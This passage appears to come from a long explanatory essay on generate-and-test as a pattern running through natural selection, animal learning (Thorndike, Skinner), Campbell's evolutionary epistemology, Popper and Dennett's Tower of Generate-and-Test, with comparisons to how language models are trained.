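# Layers of generate and test: natural selection, learning, planning, culture and language models

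## Generate and test, and the four kinds of creature

Generate and test is a way of finding something that works without knowing beforehand what will work. A process produces candidates, checks each against some criterion and keeps those that pass. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022), the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton gives the example of Thomas Edison's search for a lamp filament. A usable filament had to meet several requirements at once, and candidates often failed one or more of them, such as durability. Natural selection follows the same pattern without an inventor. Organisms vary, and the variations that help them survive and reproduce become more common.

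Many psychologists and philosophers have thought that this pattern applies well beyond biology. Bickhard and Campbell, in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, consider it the best form of explanation for "phenomena of fit", cases where one thing matches the demands of another. It appeals partly because it presupposes no intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (1975), insisted that psychology must not explain intelligence by assuming more of it. A bolder idea is that evolution, itself a case of generate and test, produced animals that run faster and safer versions of the process in their heads, and that some of those animals went on to run it together through language and culture.

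### Blind is not the same as random

Variation is blind when whatever produces the candidates has no prior information about which will succeed. Blind variation need not be random. Someone who has forgotten the code of a lock might try every number in order from 000, with no idea which one will open it. Simonton lists this kind of systematic search among the procedures that can produce blind variations. He also concedes that his earlier work caused confusion by treating blind variation as random variation. The psychologist Donald Campbell, who proposed the theory in 1960, never required variation to be random.

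In Simonton's account, blindness comes in degrees. He measures it with a number *v*, between 0 and 1, for how much the creator of an idea already knows about its usefulness. The closer *v* is to 0, the blinder the idea. When James Watson used molecular models to work out how the four bases of DNA pair up, he knew that one of four combinations had to fit, so Simonton puts *v* for each at about a quarter. For someone digging for fossils at a site that may hold none, *v* starts at zero.

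Biologists use a stricter notion. Kronfeldner (2010) explains in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited* that they regard a mutation as undirected when its chance of occurring does not depend on whether it would be useful. If mutations from form A to form B happen more often than mutations from B to A, they are directed only if the difference arises *because* B is fitter. Mutations are far from equally likely, since some stretches of a genome mutate faster than others and ultraviolet light raises the rate, but biologists still count them as undirected.

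The two notions differ when the searcher has a little information. Suppose the owner of the lock tries family birthdays first. Those codes come early because they are more likely to be right, so the search is directed and, by the biologists' standard, not blind. But the owner does not know which birthday will work, if any does, and Campbell later said that by "blind" he meant only "unjustified" in this sense. Kronfeldner prefers the biologists' definition when the question is whether thinking resembles evolution, since a definition made to cover both would settle the question in advance. She has a point, because nearly every search that can fail is blind in Campbell's looser sense, so we learn little about a search from being told that it is blind in that sense.

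### Dennett's four kinds of creature

In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) arranged the versions of generate and test as the floors of a building he called the Tower of Generate-and-Test, with a different kind of creature on each floor.

A *Darwinian creature* has its behaviour fixed at birth, so only its lineage can improve. Mutation and the recombination of genes produce new designs, and the environment removes the bad ones.

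A *Skinnerian creature*, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, learns during its life by acting and repeating what brought reward. For this it needs inborn reinforcers, signals such as a pleasant taste that mark an outcome as good. Dennett remarks in *Kinds of Minds* that a creature born with reward and punishment reversed would be doomed.

A *Popperian creature* tests possible actions in an internal model and discards bad ones before acting. The philosopher of science Karl Popper said this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". The model can be incomplete, but it must contain enough accurate information, inherited or learned, that most actions that do well in it would also do well in the world.

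A *Gregorian creature* thinks with tools, words and methods that others made. Dennett named it after the psychologist Richard Gregory, who observed that a pair of scissors is both a result and a source of intelligence, because whoever is given them can quickly and safely do something that was hard before. Gregory considered words to be the same sort of tool for the mind.

The kinds are best read as nested. People learn from reward and have plenty of inborn wiring, so they are Skinnerian and Darwinian creatures as well as Popperian and Gregorian ones. Dennett called the tower "outrageously oversimplified" from the start. Much later, in his *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), he described the four kinds as "cartoons or caricatures" of real minds, with other creatures in between. Experiments are needed to find out whether real animals fit such a tower.

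The third kind has the least settled boundary. Dennett sometimes counts a creature as Popperian if it uses any information about its surroundings to sort its options before acting, which would include fish and even many invertebrates. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, objects that this standard is too weak. An animal that has only learned to link a smell with sickness would meet it, although nothing inside the animal works out what an action would lead to. He argues that the process is still generate and test only if the creature has some internal means of assessing consequences. The definition above follows the stricter reading.

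### One food source and 64 ways to open it

We can count the differences in an invented example. A creature must perform three steps in order to open a food source, and each step has four options, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible sequences. One sequence gives food, eight kill the creature, and the other 55 do nothing.

Each Darwinian creature is born with one sequence and performs no other. If the sequences are spread evenly over a population of 6,400, then 100 creatures feed (1 in 64), 800 die at the source (8 in 64) and 5,500 get nothing, which is also fatal if there is no other food. An individual's odds are poor, but the lineage's are much better, because the 100 survivors pass on their sequence and, barring mutations, all their offspring feed.

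A Skinnerian creature tries the 64 sequences in random order without repeating any, and it stops when it finds food or dies. The 55 harmless sequences only delay the result. Of the other nine, eight are fatal and one leads to food, and each is equally likely to come up first, so the creature has a 1/9 chance of finding the food before it dies. The search ends after 6.5 attempts on average. Remembering failures shortens the search slightly but doesn't make it safer, because a creature that forgot them and repeated harmless sequences would still have a 1/9 chance.

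So the learner is much more likely than the Darwinian creature to eat (11% against under 2%), but also much more likely to be killed by the source (89% against 12.5%). Persistent trial and error is worth the risk here only where going without food is about as deadly as the source. If the source never changes, learning looks even worse over generations, because each learner's discovery is lost when it dies and every descendant faces the same eight fatal sequences. Learning has the advantage when the right sequence changes too often for inheritance to keep up.

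If the creature has a model that correctly identifies seven of the eight fatal sequences and makes no other mistakes, it never performs those seven. The remaining 57 sequences include one fatal one and one good one. Either is equally likely to come up first, so the chance of success is 1/2. In general, the chance is 1/(1 + *f*), where *f* is the number of fatal sequences the creature might still try.

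This model makes the first attempt much safer but barely helps the creature find food. It cuts the chance that the first attempt kills from 1 in 8 to 1 in 57, but raises the chance that it feeds only from 1 in 64 to 1 in 57. The search now takes longer, about 19 attempts on average, because fewer sequences can end it. The creature also depends on the model being right, because if the model wrongly rejected the one sequence that gives food, the creature would never eat.

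The Gregorian creature hears the sequence from someone who knows it, performs it and eats. Its chance of success is 1 if the advice is correct and the creature can follow it. If the knowledge came from Skinnerian searchers who learned nothing from one another's deaths, an average of eight died before one found the food.

Four questions bring out what differs between the layers: what varies, what tests it, what is kept, and who pays for errors.

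| Creature | What varies | What tests it | What is kept | Who pays for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Inborn sequences, across a population | The food source, through survival and reproduction | The sequence, in the genes of offspring | Every creature with a bad sequence |
| Skinnerian | One creature's actions, over time | The food source, through an inborn reward signal | A habit, for one lifetime | The creature that tries the action |
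| Popperian | Sequences the creature considers | The internal model, then the food source | The sequence that passes both tests | Nobody, for the seven the model rules out; the creature, for the eighth |
| Gregorian | Sequences that other individuals tried | Those individuals' experience | The answer, in words or other records | The earlier searchers |

A Popperian creature's model contains information that either the creature acquired in earlier and milder encounters or its ancestors acquired by dying. The phrase "hypotheses die in our stead" leaves this out. The table's final column therefore depends on how far back one traces the harm.

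The example also gives no credit for partial success, which makes every search in it harder than many real ones. If the source clicked as soon as the creature got a step right, and nothing was fatal, the creature could work out the steps one at a time, in at most 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 tries instead of as many as 64. How much a test reveals matters as much as who runs it, and it matters a great deal in machine learning.

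### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function made of many simple units in layers. Each connection between units has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The model receives text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A model stores everything it retains from training in its weights, and large models have many billions of them.

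Training usually adjusts the weights by *gradient descent*. A formula measures how wrong the network's output was. Calculus then gives, for each weight, whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, and how steeply. The training program moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For a single weight *w* the step is

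*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is the error and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. It is as though the food source, after each failed attempt, indicated how to correct all three steps at once.

In *reinforcement learning* a system acts, receives a score called a reward, and changes so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. There are two broad approaches. A *model-free* learner estimates the value of actions from past reward alone. At the food source, it would store how much reward each sequence had brought. A *model-based* learner chooses actions by predicting their outcomes, so it would store what each step does. If it learned that one step now released poison, it could avoid every sequence containing that step without trying any of them. The model-free learner would have to try the sequences to find out. Model-free learners roughly correspond to Skinnerian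 creatures and model-based learners to Popperian ones. "Model" here means a model of the world, so a language model can learn by a model-free method.

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text, much of it written by people. *Fine-tuning* trains the same weights further, either on examples of good answers or by reward. In fine-tuning by reward, the model typically writes several answers to a question, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make answers like the better ones more likely.

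A model can also improve at a task after its weights have stopped changing. *In-context learning* is improvement that comes from material in the model's input. For example, if a user invents a code, shows the model three words with their coded forms and asks for the coded form of a fourth, the model can often supply it, but it retains nothing of the code once that input is gone. In *tool use*, the model writes a request, such as a web search, a calculation or program code, and other software carries it out and returns the result to the model's input.

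One language model can go through all of these stages, and it is unclear which stage matches which of Dennett's layers. Pretraining comes before any use of the model and supplies most of its abilities, as evolution does for a newborn animal. But it also resembles learning, because it changes a single network through experience. Much of that experience consists of things people wrote down, which on Dennett's scheme is the material of Gregorian creatures, so material from the top layer seems to enter at the first stage. Fine-tuning by reward looks Skinnerian, since the model produces answers and the better-scoring ones become more likely, but a failed answer does not endanger the model. A model that writes out and rejects several plans before it acts looks Popperian, if the rejected plans really were worse.

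Gradient descent poses a problem for the whole comparison. The first of the four questions is what varies, but in ordinary pretraining the training program computes each change to the network directly from the error. There is no population of rival networks, and the program doesn't pick the best from a set of candidate changes. Learning in which the environment determines the change, and no variants are tried and rejected, is called *instructive learning*. If pretraining is instructive learning, the stage that gives a language model most of its abilities may not be generate and test.

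## Learning and knowledge as selection: from Thorndike to Skinner, 1898–1981

Much of the early evidence on whether learning is a form of selection came from Edward Thorndike, a young researcher at Columbia University who distrusted anecdotes about clever pets. He complained that dogs get lost hundreds of times and nobody notices, but if one finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers, the story soon circulates. His *Animal Intelligence* (1898) instead reported timed experiments that others could repeat. The psychologist Eliot Hearst describes them as the first deliberate and extended use of the experimental method to study animal learning.

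### Thorndike's puzzle boxes

Thorndike shut hungry cats, dogs and chicks in enclosures that they could open by a simple act, such as pulling a loop of cord or pressing a lever. He left food outside and recorded how long each animal took to escape. A cat new to a box clawed and bit at everything and tried to squeeze out until one of these movements happened to open the box. Thorndike then put the cat back and timed it again.

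One of Thorndike's cats took 160 seconds to escape from a box that opened when it pulled a wire loop at the front. Its next times were 30, 90, 60 and 15 seconds, and by the last of its 24 trials it was getting out in six or seven. Thorndike argued that the slow, uneven decline showed the cat was not reasoning, because a cat that had worked out what the loop did would have pulled it promptly every time afterward. Another cat, in a box with a thumb latch, escaped after nine and a half minutes, then after 100 seconds, then after 50. Its next escape took 15 minutes, and in its final trial it had not escaped after an hour.

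That cat plainly hadn't understood the latch. The gradual learning curves are weaker evidence against understanding, since an animal might grasp that the loop matters and still need practice to pull it well. Some boxes also gave a cat little evidence to reason from. In one, the string from the loop to the bolt ran outside, where the cat couldn't see it. Another had no mechanism, and Thorndike released the cat whenever it licked itself. Cats learned this too, although the lick shrank over time to a quick turn of the head.

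Thorndike also tried to teach animals directly. In each of 13 tests, a chick that had failed to open a box watched another chick open it between 18 and 54 times. Only one of the watchers then succeeded, which Thorndike attributed to accident. He also failed to teach a cat to open a thumb latch by pressing the latch with the cat's paw. The animals seemed to learn only acts they had first produced themselves, as one would expect if learning selects among an animal's own variations. This counts against instructive learning in these cases.

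Thorndike called the process "selection", and in 1911 he stated it as the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation and more likely to recur. Those closely followed by discomfort become less firmly connected and less likely to recur. To avoid guessing at feelings, he defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to preserve. He warned that what satisfies an animal is not always good for it, and gave overeating and drunkenness as examples.

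Another psychologist, Stevenson Smith, had suggested that repetition could explain the learning without any help from reward. Thorndike tested the suggestion on an imaginary animal with three possible responses, only one of which ends its trouble. If the animal tries them in random order, never repeats one and stops when it succeeds, the right response occurs in every episode and each wrong response in only half of them, so repetition alone would favour the right one. But real animals often repeat a failing response many times. If this one makes each wrong response six times before changing, each wrong response occurs three times per episode on average and the right one only once. Repetition alone would then favour the wrong responses, so success itself must contribute to the learning.

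Instinct and past experience determined what Thorndike's cats did first in a box, so their behavior did not vary at random, and he rejected the idea that any animal's movements do. A cat that had clawed its way out of one box clawed more and squeezed less in the next. But he observed that its first actions in a new box did not depend on any understanding of how that box worked. In the previous section's terms, the variation was blind to the particular solution but carried the results of earlier selection.

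The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain had described much of this decades before, in *The Senses and the Intellect* (1855) and *The Emotions and the Will* (1859). According to the Victorian Web's summary, an animal in pain may happen to make a movement that brings relief, keep it up while the pain lasts, and so come to associate the two. Bain thought that inventors also depended on many trials and needed a fascination with their subject to persevere. Simonton's *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation* (2015) names Bain's 1855 book, rather than Darwin's *Origin of Species*, as the historical antecedent of Campbell's theory. The *Origin* appeared four years later, so the idea of learning by trial and error did not originally come from Darwin.

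### Campbell's ten levels

Donald Campbell turned these observations into a general theory of knowledge, first in a 1960 paper and then in a long 1974 chapter called "Evolutionary Epistemology" (epistemology is the theory of knowledge). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* credits him with coining the chapter's title term. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, he declined to be called the founder of the subject, which he regarded as having "sprung up all over for a hundred years or more".

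Campbell claimed that blind variation and selective retention underlie every real gain in knowledge and every improvement in the fit between a system and its surroundings. The process requires a source of variation, a consistent way of selecting, and a means of preserving or copying the selected variants. Without consistent selection, learning fails. A cat could learn nothing from a puzzle box if the loop that opened it moved unpredictably between trials. Campbell also noted that variation and preservation work against each other. A creature must change some of its habits to find anything new, but it would lose what it had already found if it changed them all.

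Campbell used the term *vicarious selector* for an internal test that stands in for a slower or more dangerous test by the environment. A sweet taste, for example, stands in for nourishment, so an animal can accept or reject a food in seconds without waiting to find out whether the food keeps it alive. The stand-in can be wrong, since saccharin tastes sweet but supplies no energy. Thorndike's satisfying states are vicarious selectors, and his warning about overeating and drunkenness describes cases where they fail. The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, lists vicarious selectors as one of the three basic ideas of Campbell's framework.

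In 1974 Campbell listed ten levels at which he thought the process operates. Some of the examples below, such as the honeybee's dance, are his.

| Level | Example | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Problem solving without memory | A single-celled animal in harmful water keeps changing direction until the water improves | Living or dying wherever it happens to be |
| 2. Sensing at a distance | A bat detects a wall by its echo | Finding obstacles by collision |
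| 3. Habit | A practised cat pulls the loop at once | Searching afresh on every occasion |
| 4. Instinct | A spider spins its first web without practice | Learning by each individual |
| 5. Thought about things in view | A chimpanzee looks at a box and a hanging banana, then puts the box underneath | Trying out the movements physically |
| 6. Thought supported by memory | A mathematician works on a proof while lying in bed | Having the problem in view |
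| 7. Observation and imitation | An animal avoids a place where it saw another die | Exploring for oneself |
| 8. Language | A honeybee's dance directs other bees to flowers | Following the explorer or watching it |
| 9. Cultural accumulation | Farmers use methods refined over centuries | Rediscovery by every generation |
| 10. Science | Researchers test a theory by experiment | Leaving the choice of beliefs to custom and authority |

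The levels are not a simple sequence in time. Campbell placed instinct after habit because he agreed with the psychologist James Mark Baldwin and others that animals may learn a useful pattern of behavior anew in each generation before it becomes inherited.

### Shortcuts that still contain a search

Campbell recognized that vision, memory and language are shortcuts that save a great deal of trial and error. A person with good eyesight, for example, can find a door without walking into walls. Campbell argued that blind variation and selection produced these shortcuts in the first place, and that each one still contains a blind search at some level, which replaces a more wasteful search in the outside world.

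A ship's radar illustrates the claim about operation. It sends out pulses in every direction, regardless of where the rocks are. Most pulses hit nothing, but a few come back, and the crew steers by these echoes. The search is as blind as finding rocks by running into them, but a wasted pulse does almost no harm. Bats do much the same with sound.

A search of this kind is harder to find in vision. An eye mostly receives light from the sun or a lamp that has scattered off surrounding objects, so it doesn't have to send out trial signals. Bickhard and Campbell acknowledge that models grouping vision with echolocation, sonar and radar are less widely accepted than more familiar cases of selection. Natural selection produced the eye, but that doesn't show that vision itself works by selection. The claim that a process works by selection needs separate evidence at each level, and for some levels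 there is very little.

Thought is the most disputed of these levels. Between 1913 and 1920, the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler set problems for chimpanzees on Tenerife. Almost all learned to move a box under a hanging banana and climb on it, and two discovered how to join two rods to reach food outside the cage. The chimpanzees would often pause and then carry out the whole solution smoothly, unlike Thorndike's cats. Köhler called this "insight". In Campbell's view, the animal tried out movements in thought during the pause, then carried out the ones that had worked.

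Köhler's later writings lend this some support. Gary Cziko's *Without Miracles* (1995) discusses a puzzle that Köhler used. A rectangle sits inside a circle, with one corner at the centre and the opposite corner on the circle's edge, and the solver must find the length of the diagonal that joins the other two corners. The answer is obvious once the solver draws the second diagonal, because that line is a radius and a rectangle's diagonals are equal. Köhler asked why anyone would think of drawing that line before knowing what it would show. Cziko answers that the brain produces one way of seeing the figure after another until it recognises one that works.

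Köhler's question is a real difficulty for anyone who treats insight as an explanation. Cziko's answer is only a possibility, because it relies on readers' memories of struggling with the puzzle, and people who saw the answer at once have no such memories. We also can't tell from a chimpanzee's pause how many options the animal considered or where they came from.

### Popper: theories that die in our place

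Campbell wrote his 1974 chapter for a volume about Karl Popper, who had reached a similar view from the philosophy of science. In "Of Clouds and Clocks", a lecture of 1965, Popper summarised the growth of knowledge in a short formula:

P₁ → TS → EE → P₂

An organism or a scientist starts with a problem (P₁) and produces tentative solutions (TS). Error elimination (EE) removes some of them, and whatever survives brings a new problem (P₂), which generally differs from the first. For example, animals that evolve the ability to live on land must then avoid drying out.

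Popper applied the formula to species' body plans, animals' behaviour and physicists' theories, treating them all as tentative solutions. They differ in how errors are removed. Natural selection may kill the organism that carries the error, but a warning organ such as an eye lets an animal give up a dangerous movement and live. Human language also lets people describe a theory and argue about it, and a theory on paper can fail without harming anyone. Popper liked to compare an amoeba with Einstein. He said that both proceed by trial and error, but that the amoeba cannot examine its expectations because they are part of its body, while Einstein could write his down and look for their faults.

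In a 1977 lecture at Darwin College, Cambridge, Popper returned to this thought and drew a moral hope from it. If natural selection favoured minds because they let bad ideas die in place of their owners, people might some day learn to eliminate opinions by criticism instead of killing one another. In the same lecture, he withdrew his well-known claim that the theory of natural selection is almost a tautology, a statement true by definition. He now held that biologists can state the theory in a testable form, and that in this form it has exceptions, because some traits spread for other reasons.

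The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a tension in Popper's views. He believed that science can get closer to the truth, whereas biological evolution produces diversity and has no single destination. One reply is that species adapt to many different ways of life, while rival theories of planetary motion, for example, are about the same planets, so they can converge. But they will do so only if scientists choose between them by how well they agree with observation. People also choose ideas because they are fashionable or convenient, and nothing in the formula excludes this. For Popper's purpose, the test must therefore be sensitive to truth.

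### Skinner's three levels

B. F. Skinner set out the simplest of these schemes in "Selection by Consequences" (*Science*, 1981). He held that the consequences of past behaviour explain present behaviour and act at three levels.

Natural selection of inherited behaviour is the first layer of generate and test. *Operant conditioning*, the kind of learning for which Dennett named his Skinnerian creatures, selects behaviour in a comparable way within a lifetime. It is Thorndike's law of effect without the reference to satisfaction, and mathematical modellers later formulated its resemblance to natural selection exactly for some learning rules. Operant conditioning also depends on natural selection, which made creatures capable of being reinforced and determined many of the things that reinforce them.

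His third level is culture. Someone finds a better way to make a tool, grow food or teach a child, and the result reinforces that person, which is still operant conditioning. In Skinner's view, a culture evolves when such practices help the group that follows them solve its problems. He insisted that what matters at this level is the effect on the group rather than the rewards to individual members.

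This claim is the weakest part of the paper. Smoking spread around the world because it rewarded smokers, despite its effects on the health of whole populations. A group's success can select its practices only if groups stay different from one another for a long time and the successful ones either outlast their rivals or are copied by them. Skinner said little about how this happens. Campbell was more careful. He mentioned the survival of entire societies but gave more weight to borrowing between groups, and he added that people within a group imitate some members more than others. These routes favour different practices, since a custom that is easy to copy may do nothing for the group that copies it.

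| | Campbell | Popper | Skinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Ten, nested in one another | One formula for all life and science | Three |
| What varies | Movements, thoughts, customs, theories | Tentative solutions to a problem | Inherited traits, acts, practices |
| What tests it | The environment, or a vicarious selector | Death, warning signals or criticism | Survival, reinforcement, success of the group |
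| What is kept | Knowledge, which then guides later searches | The surviving solution, along with a new problem | Genes, habits, customs |
| Place of thought | A search that stands in for action | A source of theories that others can criticise | Behaviour, with no level of its own |

The bottom row shows the sharpest disagreement. Skinner's scheme has no stage at which a creature tests an action before performing it. He regarded thinking as another form of behaviour, shaped by its consequences in the same way. Dennett's 1975 defence of the law of effect was largely an attempt to add such an inner test.

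### Do inventors vary blindly?

Human problem solvers nearly always start with what is likely, as the owner of the lock did by trying family birthdays first, so many critics have concluded that human variations aren't blind. The philosopher Paul Thagard objected in 1980 that scientists devise their ideas to solve particular problems, whereas mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs. Edward Stein and Peter Lipton addressed the same difficulty in 1989. Scientists consider only a tiny fraction of the hypotheses that might fit their evidence, and they do much better than they would by guessing blindly.

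Stein and Lipton did not think that this ruined the comparison with evolution, because natural selection also works with what earlier selection has built. Feathers, for example, probably kept animals warm before they helped any to fly, and a feathered animal is closer to flight than a bare one. Features like these, which evolved for one use and made another easier to reach, are called *preadaptations*. Stein and Lipton argued that they guide evolution in the way that rules of thumb guide scientists. This is a good reply, but accepting it means giving up the idea that scientific guesses are blind in any simple sense.

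Campbell had prepared an answer in 1960, when he defined "blind" by three conditions. The trials must not depend on the circumstances in which they occur. A correct trial must be no more likely at one point in the series than at another. And a new trial must not use the direction of the last error to correct it. The owner of the lock breaks the second condition by trying birthdays first. Campbell would reply that the owner is using knowledge that someone gained earlier through blind trials, and that the search becomes blind again where this knowledge runs out. Popper accepted much the same point in his response to Campbell in the 1974 volume.

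Campbell had a similar answer for trials that correct the last error. He argued that if a searcher seems to know which way to move, another process must be searching blindly at a different level and signalling that the searcher is getting closer. Gradient descent breaks his condition that a trial must not correct the last error. By his argument, a hidden blind search would have to supply the direction of each step, but an ordinary gradient calculation contains no such search.

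Whether any observation can count against the thesis, given answers like these, depends on which of Campbell's two claims is in question. A case from immunology makes the difference clear. In 1940 the chemist Linus Pauling proposed an instructive theory, in which a foreign substance acts as a mould around which the body shapes an antibody to fit. In 1957 Frank Macfarlane Burnet proposed a selective theory, in which the body already has a great variety of cells, each making its own antibody, and the foreign substance causes the cells that happen to fit to multiply. Experiments could distinguish the two theories. In 1964 Edgar Haber showed that no mould was necessary. He unfolded fragments of antibodies and let them refold with none of the foreign substance present, and they recovered their ability to bind it.

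The claim about operation can be tested if someone specifies the level and the variants in advance. If Pauling had been right, the claim would have been false for antibodies. That would not have refuted the claim about origin, because Campbell could have said that blind mutation and selection produced the moulding mechanism. Almost no discovery about how a particular mechanism works would refute the claim about origin. Thorndike's attempts to teach his cats also fairly tested the claim about operation, because a cat that learned the latch from having its paw moved would have learned without producing the act itself.

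The words "at some level" make the thesis untestable in its general form, because if investigators find no blind search in one place, a defender can always propose another. Simonton's *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2021) treats the thesis as both a philosophical proposition and a psychological hypothesis, and argues that the two reinforce each other. They do so less than he suggests, because the philosophical proposition, that nobody can use knowledge they do not yet have, is true of nearly any search that can fail. Psychologists therefore cannot infer from it whether inventors consider a thousand options or two.

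Partial information makes the thesis even harder to assess. Cziko gives the example of a child who calls a butterfly a bird. Her father corrects her, but she can't tell from the correction whether the colour, the size or the visits to flowers made the difference, so she has to guess. Cziko concludes that adults cannot directly instruct a child in what words mean. But the correction rules out some guesses, and a fuller explanation would rule out many more. The claim that the learner still has to do some searching becomes less interesting as the amount of searching shrinks.

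More specific versions of the idea avoid this problem. Bramley and colleagues (2023) argue that minds produce new ideas by making small, random changes to the ones they already hold. They see this as both a core limitation of minds and part of why minds work. An inventor who worked this way would benefit from past success by starting near it, but wouldn't know which small change would help. The proposal would be wrong if people regularly jumped to distant solutions, or if their small changes tended from the start to go in the right direction.

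## Dennett's tower, 1975–2018

In October 1974 Dennett read a paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away". Behaviourists had tried for decades to explain all learning by the law of effect, and they kept finding cases it did not seem to cover. Dennett was a critic of behaviourism, and *Brainstorms* (Dennett, 1981) reprinted the paper directly after an essay attacking Skinner. But he agreed with the behaviourists that some version of the law must appear in any adequate explanation of intelligent behaviour, and he argued that we can know this without doing experiments.

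### The argument of 1975

The argument has six steps.

1. *An account of intelligence must not presuppose intelligence.* Economists may assume that buyers and sellers know what they want and can reason about how to get it. Psychologists may not, because they have to explain how there come to be such creatures at all. Nor may they appeal to an intelligent creator or put a clever little person at the controls inside the head.
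2. *Natural selection meets this demand.* It explains why a spider's web suits the spider's needs, and no part of the explanation refers to a purpose or to anyone's understanding.
3. *The law of effect repeats the process within a life.* An animal has a large stock of more or less arbitrary links between situations and responses. Reinforcement makes some of them recur, and the others die out. Natural selection also explains the reinforcers, because animals that happened to find food rewarding and injury unpleasant left more descendants.
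4. *The behaviourists' version of the law can select only acts that the animal has performed.* An act that an animal merely considers has no effect on its surroundings, so nothing there can reward it. Yet people, and apparently monkeys, often work out what to do in advance.
5. *An "inner environment" can do the selecting.* Dennett meant any part of the brain that reacts to a potential act and makes the animal more or less likely to perform it. Some mutants would have inner environments that favoured bad acts. A lucky few would have ones that mostly favoured good acts, and these animals would learn faster and more safely than the rest.
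6. *Nothing else could do the job.* All genuine learning and invention must involve generate and test at one level or more.

Behaviourists explained the cases in step 4 by proposing further rewards. Rats that had explored an empty maze later found food there sooner than rats new to the maze, although nothing had obviously rewarded their exploring. Some behaviourists replied that exploring was itself rewarding because it satisfied a curiosity drive. When a person did something clever and new, they assumed that the person had been rewarded for something similar before. Dennett complained that they had no evidence for these rewards except that the theory needed them. In the essay on Skinner, he said he would have accepted Skinner's view of people if they handed their wallets to a robber only after conditioning, and kept doing so after the robber had shown them that the gun was empty.

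Dennett took care that the inner environment in step 5 was not just the little person in the head under another name. It is a mechanism, so it can sort potential acts only by their physical features in the brain, and it sorts them well only if those features reliably correlate with the results the acts would have. Similarly, reward from outside cannot improve a kind of response that has different results every time.

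Dennett found working examples in artificial intelligence, where many programs already had one part that proposed solutions and another that accepted or rejected them by stored criteria. He also admired how programmers handled the demand in step 1. A programmer might first divide a task among imaginary clerks, such as one who recognises questions and another who ignores irrelevant readings of them. The programmer then divides each clerk's job among several stupider clerks, and repeats this until the remaining clerks need only pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. A program that runs shows that the task can be done without the intelligence the programmer first assumed in the clerks.

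### The step that carries the weight

Steps 1 to 5 show at most that generate and test *can* explain intelligence without presupposing it. The paper's title is a stronger claim, and only step 6 can support it.

Dennett supported step 6 in two stages. He first argued that artificial intelligence is in effect the study of all possible kinds of intelligence, because programmers will use anything that works. This argument depends on Church's thesis, which is roughly that a computer can carry out any procedure a person could follow mechanically, without insight. Mathematicians cannot prove the thesis, but it is very plausible. A psychology that satisfied step 1 would have to end in procedures of this kind.

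The second stage is an argument that no program can learn without generate and test. Dennett granted that plenty of sophisticated programs do without it, but he compared them to creatures of pure instinct, because the programmer has done the designing. A system that learns redesigns itself, and the information that distinguishes the new design from all the others must come from somewhere. If all of it comes from outside, as when a programmer rewrites a program, the system has not redesigned itself. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the system is only developing, like a tadpole that grows legs, and the designing took place earlier. In every other case, the result depends partly on something accidental, such as a random event inside the system or whatever happens to reach its senses. Dennett concluded that such a system can be expected to improve only by generate and test, using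 the information it already has to reject bad contributions.

In that last move the argument goes wrong, because a system can make good use of accidental input without rejecting any of it.

Suppose a surveyor measures a wall ten times and takes the average. Each measurement contains a random error, and the average is usually closer to the true length than a single measurement. The surveyor uses all ten measurements and never proposes a length and tests it. Dennett could answer that somebody once discovered averaging by trial and error, but that would explain where the method came from, and step 6 requires a claim about how it works. Dennett called the argument intuitive and sketchy.

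A weaker conclusion survives, that generate and test lies somewhere in the history of every intelligent process. Simon, whose work on problem solving Dennett drew on, had pointed out that generate and test is inefficient unless the generator proposes mostly plausible candidates. Dennett replied that we must then ask how the generator became so selective, and that the answer will lead back to earlier learning or to natural selection. He accepted that we therefore cannot tell by inspection whether Einstein's insights were new inventions or the late results of earlier ones. The weaker conclusion rests on steps 1 and 2, which are much more secure than step 6, and it allows for much learning that is not itself selection.

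The paper also discusses how invention divides between generating and testing. The poet Paul Valéry had written that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and the other to choose, and that genius lies mostly in the choosing. Dennett accepted this division but disagreed that genius lies mostly in choosing. Some people rarely have bad ideas and hardly need to filter them, while others have many and need to filter them severely. The choosing is also not always the conscious part. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described a sleepless night, after black coffee, when ideas seemed to collide until pairs of them locked together. Dennett suggested that Poincaré had been conscious of his own generator at work, which is rare.

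### The tower, floor by floor

Dennett developed the sketch into the Tower of Generate-and-Test, which he set out at length in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996). By then he had discovered that the ethologist Konrad Lorenz had described a similar series in 1973. The floors mark gains in ability, not dated periods, since different lineages probably made the changes at different times and in overlapping ways.

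The Darwinian creature, on the ground floor of the tower, has a design that relies on its surroundings staying as they were. This often works. A weaverbird apparently builds its elaborate nest with a set of special-purpose routines, each containing only the information it needs. Dennett imagines a child who watches the bird and copies the nest, blade by blade. The two would go through the same visible steps, but the processes behind them might be very different. The bird's kind of design takes few resources and is dependable in simple, regular surroundings, but an individual cannot change it when something unexpected happens.

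A Skinnerian creature needs inborn reinforcers as well as changeable behaviour. Some early animals may have been able to vary what they did without any means of favouring the variations that worked, and they would have been no better off than their inflexible relatives. Dennett thought that psychologists of the 1990s underrated what this floor of the tower can achieve. His reason was that simple neural networks, starting from more or less random connections, had learned to recognise patterns surprisingly well. But the training is slow, and each trial takes place in the real world. Gradual training also does not explain how some animals learn certain things from a single experience.

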